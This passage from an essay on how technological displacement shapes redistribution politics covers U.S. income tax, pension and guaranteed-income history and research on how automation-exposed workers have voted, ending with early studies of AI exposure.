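| Wider suffrage, 1867 and 1884 | Slight: factories brought workers together in towns | Strong: reform groups, unions and competition between parties | Some: large protests |
| German insurance, 1883–1889 | Some: factory machines injured workers | Some: all adult men could vote, but the state suppressed socialist organizations | Strong: fear of socialism |
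| People's Budget, 1909 | Slight | Strong: Liberals competed with Labour for workers' votes | Strong: the naval race with Germany |
| Unemployment insurance, 1911 | Slight: it covered mostly seasonal and cyclical layoffs | Strong: unions already ran similar schemes for their members | Some: socialist parties were growing |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Industrialization also contributed to several of the other causes, since large unions and socialist parties would not have existed without factories. Technology therefore mattered a good deal over a century, but mostly by creating new kinds of workers who could organize, and much less by angering the workers it replaced.

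### How far the comparison with AI goes

A few reforms in two countries can't establish a general rule, especially since they influenced one another. Lloyd George, for instance, visited Germany in 1908 to study Bismarck's insurance before proposing his own. The British cases do show that decades can pass after severe disruption without any redistribution, and that a government may cut support for displaced workers soon after they riot.

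The most important difference is that most displaced workers can now vote. Parliament could hang Luddites and ignore their petitions because few of them could vote, whereas a government that treated laid-off accountants this way would lose their support and their relatives'. But the vote protects displaced workers only if enough other people side with them. Workers who felt sure of keeping their jobs would be in much the same position as the taxpayers of 1834, who paid for relief they did not expect to need.

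Speed is harder to compare. Andrew Meikle invented his threshing machine in 1786, but farmers adopted it slowly until about 1810, and the riots came 20 years later. Office software can reach millions of workers much faster. But Caprettini and Voth note that threshing was the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties, while more recent technologies have gradually displaced smaller groups, such as telephone operators. AI's effects so far look more like this gradual displacement. They would look more like those of the threshing machine if AI replaced most office work within a few years, which would also remove many of the jobs that displaced workers might otherwise move into.

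Crafts doubts that the industrial revolution is a good model for AI, because productivity grew by less than 0.4 percent a year before 1830. If AI makes economies grow much faster than that, governments will have far more income to redistribute than Parliament had in 1812. But Britain introduced pensions and social insurance after half a century in which employers needed more workers and paid them better. Workers whom AI had permanently replaced would lack that advantage.

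## Income taxes, pensions and guaranteed-income bills in the United States

Unlike most of the Luddites, nearly all white American men could vote before their country industrialized. Americans who resented the new industrial fortunes could vote out politicians. Over the following century, they helped turn several radical proposals into law, including a federal income tax and old-age pensions. A guaranteed income, the proposal most closely tied to fears of automation, passed the House of Representatives in 1970 but did not become law.

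### The income tax

The People's Party, whose members called themselves Populists, held its founding convention in Omaha in July 1892. Many of its supporters were indebted farmers who got low prices for their crops, paid high prices for manufactured goods and depended on a single railroad to reach their buyers. The party's platform, reprinted in History Matters' *The Omaha Platform*, demanded a graduated income tax, a larger money supply and public ownership of the railroads and telegraphs. It did not propose paying people who had no job, and it included the line "If any will not work, neither shall he eat."

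The railroad was the most important technology of the age. Like the Nottingham knitters, the Populists objected to how its owners used it, but they did not want to get rid of it.

The Populist Party's candidate won 8.5 percent of the vote and four states in the 1892 presidential election, according to Teaching American History's *The Populist Party Platform and Expression of Sentiments*. A depression began the next year. The Democrats, who controlled Congress, wanted to cut tariffs and needed other revenue, so in 1894 they passed a 2 percent tax on incomes above $4,000. The Populists, a third party, had called for an income tax in their platform two years earlier. It helped that the idea was familiar, since Congress had taxed incomes during the Civil War and for some years afterward.

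The tax failed at the last of the five steps to viability, survival in the courts. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan and Trust Company (1895)*, the lawyer William Guthrie arranged the test case by encouraging Charles Pollock, who owned ten shares in a trust company, to sue the company to stop it from paying the tax. Pollock's lawyers called the tax communistic. With one justice ill, the Supreme Court split 4–4. After a second hearing, it ruled 5–4 that a tax on income from property, such as rent or dividends, was a direct tax, which Congress has to divide among the states by population. The court ruled this way even though it had upheld the Civil War income tax only 14 years earlier.

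Prosperity returned around 1900 and demand for reform weakened, as the National Archives' *16th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution* notes. But the Democrats had adopted the income tax, and progressive Republicans supported it too. When progressives tried to pass another income tax in 1909, conservatives proposed a constitutional amendment instead, expecting that too few states would ratify it. The Senate approved the amendment 77–0 and the House 318–14. But three-quarters of the states had ratified it by February 1913. The Supreme Court Historical Society attributes some of this support to rising living costs and the promise of steadier federal revenue.

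A lasting income tax came 21 years after the Omaha platform, and it was small. Rates ran from 1 to 7 percent, and less than 1 percent of the population paid anything. War raised the top rate to 77 percent in 1918 and 94 percent by 1945, as the theory that links heavy taxes on the rich to military sacrifice would predict. The Second World War also extended the tax from the rich to most workers, as the number of people paying it rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million.

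The Populist demand that most resembles Bernie Sanders's AI bill, public ownership of the railroads, was much less successful. The federal government took over the railroads during the First World War but returned them to their owners in 1920.

### Share Our Wealth and the Townsend Plan

The Great Depression produced much more radical proposals. In February 1934 Huey Long, a Democratic senator from Louisiana, launched the Share Our Wealth movement. In *Carry Out the Command of the Lord*, Long (1934) promised every deserving family at least a third of the average family's wealth, and no less than $5,000 free of debt. He planned to pay for this by capping fortunes at $50 million, inheritances at $5 million and annual incomes at $1 million, according to VCU Libraries' *Economic Security*. By 1935 the movement claimed 7.7 million members, though another estimate is 4.5 million.

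Long never explained how the government would turn confiscated factories and shares into houses and cars for millions of families. His plan nonetheless worried President Franklin Roosevelt, who in June 1935 asked Congress for higher taxes on large incomes and inheritances. Congress raised the top income tax rate from 63 to 79 percent, but the new rate applied only to income above $5 million a year, and John D. Rockefeller was reportedly the only person who paid it. An assassin shot Long that September, and his movement soon collapsed.

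In 1933 Francis Townsend, an elderly doctor in Long Beach, California, wrote to a local newspaper proposing a federal pension for everyone over 60, which he soon set at $200 a month. Recipients would have to stop working and spend the money within the month. Townsend, whose slogan was "Age for leisure; youth for work," argued that this would open up jobs for younger people and create demand for what they produced.

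Townsend's proposed pension was about twice what the average full-time worker earned. An analysis titled *The Townsend Plan* puts the cost at nearly $29 billion a year, compared with a total income for all Americans of $46 billion in 1933. A UBI of $1,000 a month would cost about a tenth of today's GDP. Townsend's plan was economically hopeless, but his supporters formed the largest social movement of the decade, according to History News Network.

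The Social Security Act, which Roosevelt signed in August 1935, offered far less. A worker who averaged $100 a month for 40 years would get a pension of $35 a month, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Townsend Plan Movement*. The pensions excluded farm and domestic workers, and the first monthly payments were five years away. Workers and employers would fund them through a payroll tax. The act also gave states money to support poor old people immediately, and for years this less famous program helped more of the elderly than the pensions did.

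### Did Townsend help pass Social Security?

Historians disagree about how much credit Townsend deserves. The plan that became law had other origins. In *The Genesis of Social Security in America*, Brown (1969) recalls drafting it with a few colleagues in the autumn of 1934. They were responding to an aging population and to the decline of farm life, in which old people could rely on their families. Unlike Townsend's flat payment, the pensions they wanted would be earned through workers' contributions. Their bosses cared more about unemployment insurance, and in November Roosevelt said publicly that he didn't know if it was time for a federal law on old-age security.

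That hesitation counts against the idea that Townsend had already forced Roosevelt to act. But Brown also describes Townsend's supporters sending Congress millions of postcards. Frances Perkins, the labor secretary, later remembered Roosevelt telling her that Congress couldn't withstand this pressure without a real old-age insurance system to vote for.

Roosevelt's administration behaved as if it was worried. Mitchell (2001), in *Townsend and Roosevelt*, found that the official directing the Social Security proposals asked the FBI to investigate Townsend, and that the administration was behind a hostile congressional inquiry in 1936. In March 1935 Roosevelt wrote that he expected more serious opposition from the Townsends and Huey Longs than from former president Herbert Hoover. These fears proved exaggerated, since 71 percent of voters who favored the Townsend Plan still voted for Roosevelt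 in 1936.

Townsend probably helped get pensions through Congress but had little influence on their design. A radical movement can make a moderate bill look like the safe choice, even if its own plan has no chance. The House rejected a version of the Townsend Plan by 302 votes to 97 in 1939.

Social Security also survived review by the Supreme Court. The drafters had feared that the court would strike it down, so they based it on the federal power to tax, and the court upheld it in *Helvering v. Davis* in 1937. Republicans had campaigned against the program in 1936 and lost badly, as Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2013) recounts. Roosevelt thought the payroll tax would protect the program because people who had paid in would feel entitled to their pensions. Teaching American History's *The New Deal* quotes him as saying that with those taxes, "no damn politician can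 ever scrap my social security program," and none has in the ninety years since.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

The closest American precedent for today's debate began in the late 1950s, when computers and automatic machine tools were spreading. Unemployment also stayed high, averaging more than 5 percent in every year from 1958 to 1964.

In March 1964 a group of scientists, economists and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin. The revolutions were in automation, nuclear weapons and human rights, but the memo was mostly about automation. It argued that machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with fewer and fewer workers, so most people could no longer rely on a job for their income. It called on the government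 to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. It also called for public works, cheap housing, unions for the unemployed and some government control over how quickly companies automated.

Congress was worried enough to set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the autoworkers' leader Walter Reuther and, later, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. The New York Review of Books said that the commission's job was to dispel the fear of technological unemployment, and that the economy was already booming when the commission started work.

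*Technology and the American Economy*, the 1966 report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, rejected the idea that surging productivity was about to make jobs obsolete. Output per hour had grown about 2 percent a year in the decades before 1945 and 3.2 percent a year since 1947, but part of that acceleration came from farming, and the commission found no sharp break.

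The commission said machines had put particular people out of work in particular places, but it blamed high overall unemployment on weak demand. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," it wrote. If output per hour rises 2 percent a year and the labor force grows 1 percent, the economy has to grow about 3 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. American output grew only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, too slowly to employ everyone. After 1960 it grew more than 4.5 percent a year, helped by a large tax cut in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965.

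Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency. The report described how farm machines such as the cotton picker had driven Black workers off the land and into cities just as factories there needed fewer unskilled workers. Technology had therefore contributed to the urban poverty that would soon dominate American politics, even if it hadn't caused mass unemployment.

The commission proposed 500,000 public service jobs for people who couldn't find other work. It also asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the government pays people with incomes below a certain level and gradually reduces the payment as they earn more. Existing welfare generally cut a family's benefits by a dollar for every dollar the family earned, much as Speenhamland had. Unlike the Triple Revolution, which argued for a guaranteed income because work was disappearing, the commission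 argued that the country should provide an income floor because it had become rich enough to afford one.

The guaranteed-income proposal therefore outlived the scare. In 1968 more than 1,200 economists signed a letter calling for income guarantees. The conservative economist Milton Friedman had already popularized the negative income tax as a replacement for the welfare bureaucracy. In November 1969 a commission appointed by Johnson recommended a universal version, which *The Heineman Commission Proposal* describes.

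In a 1968 Gallup poll, 58 percent of Americans opposed guaranteeing a family of four $3,200 a year, while 78 percent favored guaranteeing enough work to earn about as much. *Income Without Work* (1966), from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, objected that the payments would go even to people who refused to work. A guaranteed income was under serious debate and would soon have a president's support, even though it lacked majority support in polls.

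### Testing a guaranteed income

The federal government also tested whether people would stop working if they had a guaranteed income. In 1968 it began an experiment with about 1,350 low-income families, mostly in New Jersey, and similar trials followed in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. Researchers assigned some families to a negative income tax and others to a comparison group. In New Jersey the guarantee ranged from half the poverty line to 25 percent above it, and families lost 30 to 70 cents of it for each dollar they earned.

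Across the trials, husbands typically worked 5 to 10 percent fewer hours than those in the comparison group, and wives worked about 20 percent fewer. Hardly anyone stopped working permanently. Supporters could accurately say that most people kept working, and opponents that the government had paid them to work less.

In February 1970 Donald Rumsfeld, who ran the federal antipoverty agency, told reporters that early data from New Jersey showed no decline in work. The fuller results came out after Congress had made its decision, and they did more damage to the next attempt at a guaranteed income. Early findings from Seattle and Denver suggested that the payments had also broken up marriages, though later researchers disputed this.

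### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

Richard Nixon, a Republican, announced his Family Assistance Plan on television in August 1969. By then unemployment was 3.5 percent and few people worried about automation. The number of Americans on welfare had roughly doubled during the decade, many cities had had riots, and almost everyone agreed that the welfare system was a mess.

The plan would have guaranteed $1,600 a year (about $10,600 in 2020 dollars) to a family of four with no other income, which was less than half the poverty line at the time. A family could have earned $720 without losing any of the payment, which would then have fallen by 50 cents for each extra dollar earned. A father who earned $2,000 would have lost $640 of the guarantee and kept $960, for a total income of $2,960. Payments would have stopped when a family earned $3,920. Adults without children would have received nothing.

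Most existing aid went to single mothers, so the bill's largest change was to make poor families with a working father eligible. In *Guaranteed Income*, a history of the bill, Guerra-Pujol (2020) notes that it would have more than doubled the number of families eligible for help. Nixon denied that it was a guaranteed income. He called it "workfare" and included a work requirement with many exemptions.

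The Correspondent's *The bizarre tale of President Nixon and his basic income bill* (2021) reports that an adviser, Martin Anderson, briefed Nixon on Speenhamland, a system of poor relief from the previous century, and says the briefing completely changed Nixon's mind. That is hard to reconcile with Nixon's later announcement of the plan, though the briefing may have encouraged him to stress work.

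In the House, the bill depended on Wilbur Mills, the Arkansas Democrat who chaired the Ways and Means Committee. He was skeptical at first. According to Time's *The Nixon and Mills Bill*, he decided that Nixon would use the issue effectively in the next elections if Democrats blocked the plan. Mills moved the hearings behind closed doors, added more money for the states and won a rule barring floor amendments. His committee approved the bill 21–3, and the House passed it 243–155 on April 16, 1970.

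House members from the 11 former Confederate states voted 79–17 against the plan, while the rest of the House voted 226–76 in favor. Southern wages and welfare payments were the lowest in the country, so the plan would have changed the most there, especially for poor Black families and the people who employed them at low wages. One Georgia congressman complained that nobody would be left to push wheelbarrows or press shirts.

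### How the plan died in the Senate

The bill then went to the Senate Finance Committee, chaired by Russell Long of Louisiana. His father, Huey Long, had wanted to give every family a share of the nation's wealth, but Russell thought a guaranteed income would reward people for not working, and he delayed the bill until after the November elections.

Conservatives on the committee argued very effectively that an extra dollar of pay could leave a poor family worse off. Such a family might also receive food stamps, subsidized housing and free medical care, and could lose some of these entirely once its income passed a certain limit. Senator John Williams of Delaware presented figures to show this. Guerra-Pujol calls his calculations flawed and misleading, but the underlying problem was real, and the administration had no good answer. Reducing the other benefits would have angered Democrats,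 and phasing them out slowly would have cost far more.

Liberals also opposed the bill. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented welfare recipients, wanted $5,500 for a family of four and campaigned to defeat it. Senator Fred Harris of Oklahoma supported a guaranteed income in principle but voted against this one because it was too small. Many recipients in northern states already got more than the bill's $1,600.

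The plan also lost supporters. Friedman, who had inspired it, turned against it in May 1970 because it added to existing programs instead of replacing them. By July Nixon had doubts. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that the president wanted to make a show of supporting the plan and have Democrats kill it: "don't let it pass, can't afford it."

On November 20, 1970, the committee rejected the bill by 10 votes to 6. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the Nixon adviser behind the plan, believed that at least 60 senators would have voted for it if it had reached the floor. Guerra-Pujol accepts this and puts most of the blame on Long. But Moynihan was not a neutral judge, and the full Senate rejected a more generous version two years later. Long's power over the committee mattered a great deal, but the bill had few committed supporters anywhere.

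Nixon tried again in 1971 with a bill called H.R. 1, according to the Nixon Library's *Welfare Reform* (2023). It offered a family of four $2,400 but no longer let them receive food stamps as well. The House passed it, but the Senate removed the family payments. Jimmy Carter's milder 1977 plan never got out of committee, according to *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun* (Alberti and Brown, 2013). In 1978 Moynihan, by then a senator, said the experiments had convinced him he had been wrong about a guaranteed income.

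Two pieces of the idea became law. The 1972 version of H.R. 1 created Supplemental Security Income, a federal minimum income for poor people whom Congress didn't expect to work because they were elderly, blind or disabled. In 1975 Congress passed the earned income tax credit, which adds to the pay of low-wage workers. Russell Long was its main sponsor. Neither program covered healthy adults without a job, the people the Triple Revolution's signers were worried about.

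Rising unemployment didn't help Nixon's Family Assistance Plan. Unemployment was 3.5 percent when Nixon announced the plan, 4.6 percent when the House passed it and 5.9 percent when the Senate Finance Committee rejected it. But few people blamed computers for the 1970 recession, and the rise was too small to show how mass unemployment would affect support for a guaranteed income.

### Alaska's dividend

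Alaska created a lasting cash payment to nearly all its residents, but under unusual conditions. Oil companies had found an enormous field on state land at Prudhoe Bay in 1968. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Governor Jay Hammond, a Republican, wanted to pay residents a dividend from the fund, partly so that they would defend it against politicians who wanted to spend it.

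The first version of Alaska's dividend would have given more to longer-term residents, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. The legislature had an equal payment ready, and the state sent its first checks, for $1,000 each, that year. Alaskans paid no new tax for this. The state had so much oil money that it had abolished its income tax in 1980.

Hammond's political calculation worked for decades. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. But oil revenue fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend to about half of what the legal formula required. The state's supreme court upheld the cut because the legislature has to approve the money each year. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. No attempt to abolish the dividend has succeeded, but it has to compete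 with schools and roads for money, as any dividend from a public AI fund eventually would.

### Andrew Yang and the pandemic payments

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur with no political experience, ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on the Triple Revolution's argument. He said that automation had destroyed millions of factory jobs and helped elect Donald Trump, and that it would soon replace truck drivers and call-center workers. He wanted to pay every adult $1,000 a month and fund much of it with a 10 percent value-added tax, a kind of sales tax that companies pay at each stage of production.

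Yang outlasted several senators and governors and made a UBI familiar to a national audience. He won about 3 percent of the vote in the New Hampshire primary and quit that night without any delegates. Unemployment was about 3.5 percent, the lowest in half a century. Like the commission's critics in 1966, he was warning about lost jobs when employers were struggling to find workers.

A month later, the pandemic closed much of the economy, and the Senate voted 96–0 for the law containing the first of the three emergency payments. The three payments together cost about $800 billion. They looked a little like Yang's plan, but politicians presented them as relief for people whom the government had told to stay home, and few expected them to continue.

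The expanded child tax credit was a more serious attempt at permanent change. In March 2021 Democrats raised the credit for one year from $2,000 per child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six, and let parents with little or no income receive all of it. Half came in monthly payments from July to December. This was close to a guaranteed income for families with children. Nixon's plan had covered the same group, but with far more conditions. The Census Bureau's broader measure of child poverty fell to 5.2 percent in 2021, the lowest on record.

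President Joe Biden wanted to extend the larger credit to 2025, Basic Income Today reported at the time. With 50 senators and no Republican support, Democrats needed every vote, but Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused. He objected to the cost, worried about inflation and wanted a work requirement for parents. The payments stopped after December 2021 without great protest, and child poverty rose to 12.4 percent the next year. Parents had received six monthly checks, too few for most of them to see the money as a right.

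### What passed, and why

The table shows how far each proposal got through the five steps to viability. Pollsters only began using scientific samples in the mid-1930s, so nobody can say whether the income tax had majority support in 1892.

| Proposal | Furthest step | What became law | Time taken | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated income tax, 1892 | Survival | A tax of 1 to 7 percent on the richest 1 percent | 21 years | Farmers' anger, competition between parties, need for revenue |
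| Public railroads, 1892 | Debate | Temporary wartime control | Never in peacetime | War |
| Share Our Wealth, 1934 | Debate | A higher top tax rate that almost nobody paid | 1 year | Depression |
| Townsend Plan, 1933 | Debate | Social Security, with much smaller pensions | 2 years, plus 5 until monthly payments | Depression |
| Guaranteed income, 1964 | Backing by a governing party | Payments for the elderly and disabled, then a credit for low-paid workers | 8 and 11 years | Welfare costs and urban poverty, after an automation scare |
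| Alaska's dividend, 1976 | Survival | An equal yearly payment to residents | 6 years | Oil |
| Yang's UBI, 2018 | Debate | Nothing | – | Fear of automation |
| Expanded child credit, 2021 | Enactment | A larger credit for one year | Weeks | Pandemic |

Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and the choice of cases affects the result. Still, the proposals that relied most on arguments about automation, the Triple Revolution's guaranteed income and Yang's UBI, did not become law in anything like their original form. Both came when unemployment was falling or already low. Congress acted much faster in response to depression and disease, because voters could see the damage without relying on a forecast. If AI caused unemployment on the scale of the 1930s, the Depression would be a better guide than the 1960s, and Congress might pass major legislation within two years.

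Any redistribution program that AI made politically viable would probably be much smaller than what campaigners asked for. Social Security offered a typical worker about a sixth of the $200 a month that Townsend proposed, and 99 percent of the population did not owe the first permanent income tax. Small programs can grow, however. Social Security and the income tax are now central to federal finance, while Huey Long's far bolder plan had almost no lasting effect.

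The programs that lasted had funding that was hard to take away, and other voters thought the recipients had earned the money. Workers had paid for their pensions, and Alaskans regarded the oil as theirs. The child credit had neither advantage, and it had an expiration date. Sanders is trying to apply Alaska's argument about oil to AI by claiming that AI is a public resource.

A program for workers replaced by AI would face a harder problem, because Congress has been very reluctant to give lasting cash support to healthy adults who don't work, except in emergencies. In 1970 Democrats and Republicans both assumed that such people could find a job if they had to. That assumption was reasonable when the commission on automation had just shown that demand could restore full employment. It would be much harder to defend if employers no longer needed millions of experienced workers who were looking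 for jobs.

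## How workers exposed to automation have voted

Healthy adults who don't work could vote out a Congress that is reluctant to support them. Factories have been replacing workers with industrial robots since the early 1990s, so recent elections show how people in a roughly similar position have voted. In Western Europe and the United States, the people and places most exposed to robots moved toward the nationalist right, which seldom promised them more redistribution. The few studies of AI itself disagree, and some find a shift to the left.

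### Separating robots from everything else

A high vote for the radical right in towns with many robots would not by itself show that robots were the reason. The radical right here means parties such as France's National Rally that combine nationalism with hostility to immigration and political elites. Most robots are in manufacturing, and factory towns differ from university towns in many other ways. Firms also buy more robots when business is good, and voters tend to stay with established parties at those times, so a simple comparison could understate the effect of robots.

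Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, tried to solve these problems using 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. For each industry, they took the share of a region's workers it had employed before robots became common, and multiplied it by the number of robots the industry had added nationally, per thousand of its workers, in the two years before an election. The sum across industries was the region's exposure. For example, if carmakers had added 4 robots per thousand workers and no other local industry used robots, a region with 10 percent of its workers in carmaking would have an exposure of 0.4 robots per thousand workers, and a region with 5 percent would have 0.2. Because the measure uses the old industry mix, it doesn't depend on how a region's economy later responded to automation.

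Anelli and colleagues next accounted for the business cycle and domestic politics by using the number of robots the same industry had added in the other 13 countries as a statistical instrument. Adoption abroad helps predict how many robots German carmakers install, but German politics should have little influence on how many robots carmakers install in Spain or Sweden. They used only the part of each country's robot adoption that adoption elsewhere could predict. That part should mostly reflect improvements in the robots.

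Finally, they compared regions within the same country at the same election, which removes the effect of anything nationwide, such as an unpopular government. They found that each extra robot per thousand workers raised the radical right's share of the vote by about 8.3 percentage points, so the first region in the example would give it about 1.7 points more than the second. Across the actual regions, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much regions vary) added 1.8 points, which is a lot for parties that averaged 5.7 percent. Without the instrument, the estimate was less than half as large.

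The method assumes that robot adoption abroad is related to local votes only through robots at home. If Chinese competition or a fall in demand hurt the same industry in all 14 countries just as it was automating, the estimate would include some of the effect of that damage on votes.

### Which Europeans changed their votes

Regional results can't show whether the people who vote differently are the ones robots threaten, so Anelli and colleagues also studied nearly 100,000 voters who had answered the European Social Survey. They couldn't measure each person's exposure to automation by current job alone, because a welder who lost his job to a robot might now be a janitor in a fast-food restaurant, a job that looks quite safe.

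Instead they estimated which job each person would probably have had in the early 1990s, based on age, sex, education and region, and how easily a machine could do that job. They multiplied the job's ease of automation by the national pace of robot adoption. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points, or by 1.3 points when they based the measure on workers' own views of which jobs technology threatened.

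They also sorted all parties into four groups by their positions on economic policy and on trade and European integration. The table shows their main estimates multiplied by one standard deviation of exposure.

| Type of party | Change in the probability of voting for it |
|---|---|
| Protectionist right, including most radical-right parties | +2.3 points |
| Protectionist left | +0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
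| Pro-trade left, including most mainstream left parties | −1.4 points |
| Pro-trade right | −1.4 points |

Exposed voters were therefore leaving the mainstream on both sides, but hardly any of the gain went to left-wing parties that opposed free trade.

These individual estimates also have a weakness. At any one election, the national pace of robot adoption is the same for everyone in a country, so the estimates compare people who differ in age, sex, education and region. Men with little education, for example, may prefer the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. When Anelli and colleagues accounted for voters' occupational class, basic values and views on gay rights, the main estimate fell by about a quarter but remained clear.

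Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) reported in a later version covering 13 countries, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, that the result also held when they accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalization. Robot adoption probably helped the radical right, although the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

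### Robots, Chinese imports and Donald Trump

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared Donald Trump's results in 2016 with Mitt Romney's in 2012 across 3,108 US counties. They measured exposure much as in Europe, using the growth in robots between 2011 and 2015. Their preferred instrument was each area's mix of industries in 1980, long before most of the robots arrived. Each additional robot per thousand workers raised Trump's share of the two-party vote by about 1.3 percentage points. Moving from a county at the 25th percentile of exposure to one at the 75th would add about 0.9 points.

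They then calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan if exposure to robots had grown 10 percent less. If it had grown 95 percent less, she would also have won Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency.

That second result is fragile because Clinton needs Pennsylvania to win, and in this calculation she carries it by a hundredth of a percentage point. A slightly smaller effect of robots would leave Trump as president. The comparable estimate without the instrument is less than half as large, and at that size only Michigan would switch to Clinton. Frey and colleagues also tried European robot adoption as an instrument, but with all their controls included, the estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

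Trade is a good comparison because Chinese imports were also eliminating factory jobs in these years. The economists David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi measured each area's exposure to Chinese imports from its industry mix, and used China's exports to other rich countries as an instrument for that exposure. They calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Clinton would have won the same three states.

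Both claims could be true, because Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by fewer than 78,000 votes combined, so almost anything that changed the minds of half a percent of voters there decided the election. Robots and imports also tended to affect different places. When Frey and colleagues accounted for Chinese imports and for jobs at risk of moving abroad, their estimate of the robots' effect hardly changed.

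In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor and his co-authors found that the reaction to imports also depended on a county's racial and ethnic makeup. Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican to Congress, while those where minorities made up most of the population became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. The same kind of economic damage therefore pushed voters in opposite directions, which counts against any theory that people who lose their jobs naturally move right.

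Trade and automation do differ in one way that matters for redistribution. Italo Colantone, who co-wrote the European studies, told Bocconi University that import competition had led to the decline of entire industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots are usually successful. A government can at least tax those firms to help the people they no longer employ.

### Why the losers seldom turned left

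These results are hard to explain if people vote mainly for their financial interests. Anelli and colleagues cite two studies in which workers whose jobs were at risk from automation wanted the government to do more about inequality. Left-wing parties offered this, but exposed workers voted for radical-right parties, which often promised low taxes to shopkeepers and other small-business owners while appealing to workers with nationalism and opposition to immigration.

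Many scholars think concern about social status explains how these workers vote. In *The Declining Middle* (2020), the political scientist Thomas Kurer followed individual workers over time in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, focusing on those in routine jobs, such as machine operators and clerks. Many kept their jobs while their occupations shrank. He concluded that feeling overtaken by other people, rather than actual poverty, led such workers to support conservative and especially right-wing populist parties. If he is right, bigger welfare payments may do little to win them back, because they still earn a wage and are concerned about their status.

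Other research fits this explanation fairly well. Peter Hall and Noam Gidron, whose work Anelli and colleagues describe, found that men with less education felt they had lost status relative to others between the late 1980s and 2014, and that people with low perceived status were more likely to support the radical right. *Polarizing Automation*, a student thesis that uses surveys from 19 European countries, found that exposed workers wanted more redistribution and held more authoritarian views, but that only the authoritarian views were linked to voting for the populist right. It found no strong evidence, however, that those views explain how exposure leads to populist-right voting.

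Loss of status can explain why money might not satisfy people, but it does little to explain why they would vote for nationalists instead of a socialist who praised the dignity of labor. Many displaced workers in the American counties that elected liberal Democrats had presumably lost status too.

Blame may help explain how these workers have voted. Politicians can promise to deport immigrants and put tariffs on foreign goods, but they can't use those measures against automation. Trump hardly mentioned technology in 2016. In experiments that Anelli and colleagues cite, people chose to lay off more immigrants when the reason for the layoffs was automation than when it was an ordinary restructuring. Other research they cite found that people favored protection from imports even when technology or weak demand had caused the job losses.

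Many Americans who were out of work recognized automation as a cause. In a 2014 survey of those aged 25 to 54, which Frey and colleagues report, 35 percent said that technology replacing jobs was a reason they weren't working, and 32 percent said the same of jobs going overseas. But no prominent politician offered to do something about automation, so the causes that parties encouraged voters to blame probably had more influence on how they voted.

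Changes in left-wing parties also made it easier for workers to leave them. Social democratic parties had moved closer to their conservative rivals on taxes and welfare, and tight budgets after the 2008 financial crisis made promises of compensation less believable. The parties had also begun to attract more teachers, social workers and other professionals, who had different priorities from factory workers.

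This explains why workers stopped voting for the mainstream left better than it explains where their votes went. Several European countries had left-wing parties that opposed both free trade and spending cuts, but exposure to robots barely increased support for those parties.

The decline of unions might partly explain why the reaction to automation has taken a right-wing form. Unions used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties, and they could tell laid-off members that the employer was to blame rather than immigrants. Automation weakens unions by moving workers into services, where fewer people belong to one. Piero Stanig told PsyPost that he and his co-authors suspected union decline played a part, but they were still collecting the data to test this hypothesis.

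These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show precisely how much each contributes. Together they suggest that exposed workers can want redistribution without voting for it, because they choose a party for other reasons. A politician who favored redistribution could try to win their votes by combining it with the other positions that attract them. Some populist-right parties have moved in this direction by defending pensions and benefits for citizens while trying to exclude immigrants from them. That could make some redistribution viable, but it would not be the universal kind that most UBI advocates have in mind.

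### What the first studies of AI have found

Robots mostly replaced manufacturing workers, while AI is best at office work. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) estimated each US county's exposure to AI from how people use Anthropic's Claude models for the tasks in different occupations. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, and those 62 contained three-quarters of the group's population. They include Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties around Seattle and Minneapolis. Muro and colleagues don't suggest that AI caused these votes. Programmers and marketers cluster in big cities, which already voted Democratic long before ChatGPT was released.

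*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest American counterpart to the robot studies. It compares the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, using the growth in job advertisements in which employers asked for AI skills, weighted by each county's mix of occupations around 2009. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure raised the Democratic share of the vote by 3.4 percentage points. The gain was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

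Researchers attribute Democratic gains in places where AI brought jobs partly to political moderates, who rewarded the Democrats for holding the White House at the time, and partly to the graduates the jobs attracted, who tend to vote Democratic.

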